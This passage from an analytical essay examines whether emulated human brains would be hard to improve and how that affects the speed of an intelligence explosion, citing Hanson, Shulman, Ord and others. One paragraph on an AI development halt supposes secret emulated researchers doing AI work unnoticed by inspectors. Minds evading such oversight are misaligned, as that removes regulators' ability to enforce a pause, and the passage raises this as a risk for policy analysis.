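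Hardware matters less if researchers duplicate one another's work. For example, if the speed of research grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, ten times the hardware makes research about three times as fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out another limit, the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. He shows that growth can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If engineers insisted on watching each more efficient emulation for six subjective months to check that it stayed sane, and the emulations ran at five times human speed, the engineers could complete at most ten rounds a year, however many computers they had.

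Nobody has measured b for emulation software. The nearest evidence is economists' estimates of a closely related quantity in AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that with such values, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it. But the estimates are very uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because developers were rapidly adding computing power during the years studied, and some of the apparent return on research may have come from the extra hardware.

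### Cheaper emulations or smarter ones

In Shulman's model, e is the number of researchers a computer can run. The loop can therefore reduce the computation each emulation needs by a factor of a thousand while leaving it exactly as intelligent as the person the engineers scanned. Opacity need not stop this, because engineers can simulate neurons more efficiently without knowing how the neurons produce thought. Ord makes a similar point about recent models of AI progress. He says that if they measure efficiency, they describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that somebody still needs to model an intelligence explosion.

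In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts and comments from 2008 onward, Yudkowsky objected to this. He found it hard to believe that anyone could make emulations thousands of times cheaper without understanding how they worked. He argued that anyone who could do that without driving the emulations insane could also upgrade them. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed, and that the large gains he expected were relative to this wasteful starting point.

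Hanson's answer is convincing for early gains such as skipping idle synapses, which requires no theory of thinking. Yudkowsky's objection applies better to later gains. Once engineers had removed the waste, they would have to replace whole circuits with simpler ones that do the same job, and someone who understood the job well enough to design the simpler circuit might also see how to do the job better. Training artificial networks to imitate the circuits would require less understanding.

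Emulations may have room to become much more efficient. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ calculations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain can do, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation. If 10¹⁵ is also the limit for emulations, their efficiency can rise about 14,000-fold, or a little under 14 doublings. With b at 1.5 and T at one year, the loop would reach that limit in less than two years and then stop.

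Hanson expected the easy savings to run out, "leaving harder nuts to crack later", and the economy to settle into a new, faster growth rate instead of accelerating without end. In the model, b would start above 1 and then fall. From his experience in AI research, he expected the later problems to be very hard, though he allowed that such a rich society might solve them.

He also doubted that the leading project would pull far ahead of others by using its own emulations, because a firm that assigns a thousand emulated engineers to research gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. Shulman replied that the firm would be foolish to sell early, since a period of private improvement would greatly increase the value of what it owned. The disagreement was mostly about who would win, but it also affects the timing. If owners rent out nine-tenths of their emulations, only a tenth of the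 hardware counts toward h, and every time in the table above becomes ten times as long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows why efficiency and capability can't simply replace each other. In its model of AI research, gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because people still have to do the tasks AI can't, and gains in capability alone stall because a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates without limit only if both kinds of gain come fast enough, which happened in 49 percent of the simulations.

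Emulations would start in a better position than the AI in this model, since a faithful copy of a good researcher could do any mental task the researcher could. But opacity would hold them back for longest if explaining the brain required a better mind than any human's. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Similarly, if explaining the brain takes someone as far above Radford as he is above the students, a million copies of an emulated Radford might make little progress, and cheaper computing wouldn't help.

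### What could end the difficulty early

Emulations would stop being hard to improve once trial-and-error search produced large gains, or once somebody understood the brain well enough to redesign it. The difficulty would also stop affecting the length of the takeoff if emulated researchers built a de novo AI that surpassed them. Any one of these would be enough. If each independently had an even chance of happening within ten years, there would be a one in eight chance that none of them did. They aren't fully independent, because an unusually tangled brain would make both search and understanding harder. But it would do little to stop emulations from building an AI that didn't work like a brain.

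Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman, calls emulation "not a stable state" because if human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated ones can design it faster. A world with emulations therefore ends up with AI unless research somehow stops for good. Shulman put a version of this argument to Hanson in their 2008 debate. He asked whether Hanson would really be unable to build a superhuman AI in a month if he first got a hundred years of study in eight hours, and then a million copies of himself running at a thousand times human speed. Each copy would live through 83 years in that month, so together they would do 83 million years of work.

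Hanson thought AI was extremely hard, but his estimate of its difficulty fits Shulman's argument rather well. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains the estimate in *Book Review*, an essay on *The Age of Em*. Hanson had informally asked AI researchers how far their own fields had advanced toward human ability in twenty years, and they told him 5 to 10 percent of the way. Alexander reports that Hanson concluded AI would take at least 400 years at that rate. Researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would do 400 years of work in less than five months. If AI required only thought, it would therefore arrive within Hanson's era of a year or two, even at this slow pace.

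But AI research also takes computing, and computers wouldn't speed up just because the researchers did. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI model can take three months or more, which would feel like at least 250 years to a researcher running at 1,000 times human speed. Faster chips might not shorten the wait that the researcher experiences, because, as Salamon points out, emulations would speed up along with the computers they ran on. In a year or two, emulated researchers could complete only four to eight such training runs one after another. They would have centuries to plan each run and could do many small experiments meanwhile, but the emulations would also compete with the training runs for chips. Salamon and Shulman are probably right about where a world of emulations would lead, but getting there could take years instead of Shulman's month.

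Emulations might also choose to wait. Salamon imagines a project that has a four-year lead over its rivals and runs its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, giving them 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI safely. The project's leader would have to be sure of the lead and patient enough to use it.

### Why later emulations would bring a sharper change

How quickly these things happen also depends on how much computing hardware is available when the first emulation works. Sandberg and Shulman argued that the change is likely to be gradual if machine intelligence arrives early and sudden if it arrives late, because a late arrival would mean that something other than hardware had delayed it.

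If hardware is the last obstacle to creating digital minds, the first success comes as soon as somebody can afford enough computers, and it uses nearly all of them. The number of digital minds can then grow only as fast as people build more computers or find more efficient software. If the last obstacle is instead a missing idea, computers keep getting cheaper while people look for it, so when somebody finds it, there is enough hardware to run a huge number of copies at once. Sandberg and Shulman call this a hardware overhang and note that it applies to emulations too.

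Hanson makes a similar distinction based on which of the three technologies that emulation needs comes last. If it is cheap computers, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If it is scanning, he expects a narrower transition that people still see coming. If it is models of brain cells, he expects a narrow transition that takes people by surprise. Biologists know least about how neurons change over hours and days, so the cell models may well come last.

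The number of emulations that could run at first depends heavily on when the first ones are made. As a rough estimate, if an emulation needs 20,000 of today's AI chips, the world's whole stock at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, too few to change the economy much. If the stock then doubled every two years, it could run about two million by the end of 2046, even with no improvement in software. The first emulations of 2046 could therefore be a research workforce thousands of times larger than today's few hundred emulation researchers.

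If opacity kept people from learning how to make emulations smarter, owners would still go on building computers and running more copies. Once someone found out how, millions of emulations could receive the improvement at once. A long period in which emulations stayed near human level could therefore end in a sudden jump. The delay would give people more time to prepare, but it would not necessarily make the change more gradual. Sandberg concludes that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". People who argue that opacity would slow emulations come close to making that case, at least when they expect emulations to arrive late.

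### Whether AI or emulation comes first

This section has so far assumed that emulations arrive in a world without very capable AI. Hanson assumes that AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then. That is hard to test exactly, because nobody has a unit for measuring such distances, but the evidence from AI's use in AI research counts heavily against it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. In 2023 AI could do research tasks that take an expert seconds, and the best systems can now do tasks that take an expert hours or days. They still have serious weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that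 experienced researchers can finish.

Hanson's assumption holds only if all this amounts to less than half of human ability and AI stays below that halfway mark until somebody emulates a human brain. Alexander challenged the assumption in 2016, complaining that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favor of informal conversations, while accepting a few enthusiasts' word that emulation was about a century away. He also pointed out that people usually build a technology before they understand the biological version. The Wright brothers, for instance, took inspiration from birds, but their airplane didn't flap its wings.

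Experts on digital minds also expect AI to come first. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 researchers and forecasters what kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median answers gave a 50 percent chance to a machine-learning system, 15 percent to a brain simulation, and 20 percent to nobody ever creating a digital mind. This isn't quite the same question, since an AI could surpass human ability without having any experiences, but the reasons people gave apply to ability as well. Some mentioned the disappointing results of past simulation projects and the far greater investment in machine learning. One said emulations would come first only if machine learning stalled. The sample overrepresented people who take digital minds seriously, so it probably gave emulation at least as high a chance as a survey of the public would.

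AI might then bring emulation much closer by tracing neurons in scans, designing experiments and looking for the update rules. But some of the work is physical and slow. To scan a human brain in a year, technicians or robots would have to prepare more than a million cubic-millimeter blocks of tissue and run roughly 16,000 microscopes. They would want to succeed with a mouse first, since a scan that missed something important would destroy a human brain for nothing. Even with superhuman AI running the project, a year from start to finish would be optimistic.

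AI would keep improving during that year. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could already do the work of at least millions of them. On current figures, all the AI chips in the world could run only about 2,000 human emulations. If AI reached that level and its developers kept improving it, the first emulations would be few, expensive and already behind AI. Whether people could make them smarter would then have almost no effect on the length of the takeoff.

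### When the difficulty would still matter

The opacity of emulations could still affect the pace of change if something stopped AI short of human level for a long time. Current methods might stop working, though nothing in the recent record suggests they will soon. Governments might also agree to halt AI development.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a thought experiment about such a halt. A company called OpenMind turns to human emulation during an AI pause, after emulating flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. It expects to spend a long time fixing cognitive faults by "trial-and-error tweaking" of the connectome and other settings. Some people in the story find this reassuring, because humanity has had some success at giving human brains human values. In that world, emulations might be the most capable minds anyone was allowed to improve, and the difficulty of improving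 them could determine how fast everything else progressed.

The halt would have to last until somebody built an emulation, which might take decades without more advanced AI to help. It would also have to permit emulation, and rules that restricted large computing centers might not, since one emulation would need some 20,000 chips. It would have to stop emulations from doing AI research, because a secret group of emulated researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would gain 83 subjective years for every month inspectors failed to notice it. Finally, governments would have to decide how much anyone could alter an emulation before it counted as a new AI.

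Even a halt that met all these conditions might not keep emulations near human level until it ended. Suppose it lasted thirty years and the first emulation arrived halfway through. If emulated scientists ran at a constant five times human speed, they would have 75 subjective years before the halt ended, not the 200 they are assumed to need. If their speed started at five times human speed and doubled every two years, they would reach 200 in the twenty-third year of the halt, about seven years before it ended.

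The difficulty would also matter to people who wanted to become emulations, even in a world full of advanced AI. Someone who hoped to keep up with AI after uploading would need others to improve their mind without turning them into somebody else. They might have to wait a long time for that, in both subjective and calendar time, because a mistake would harm them more than it would harm a firm with a thousand spare copies.
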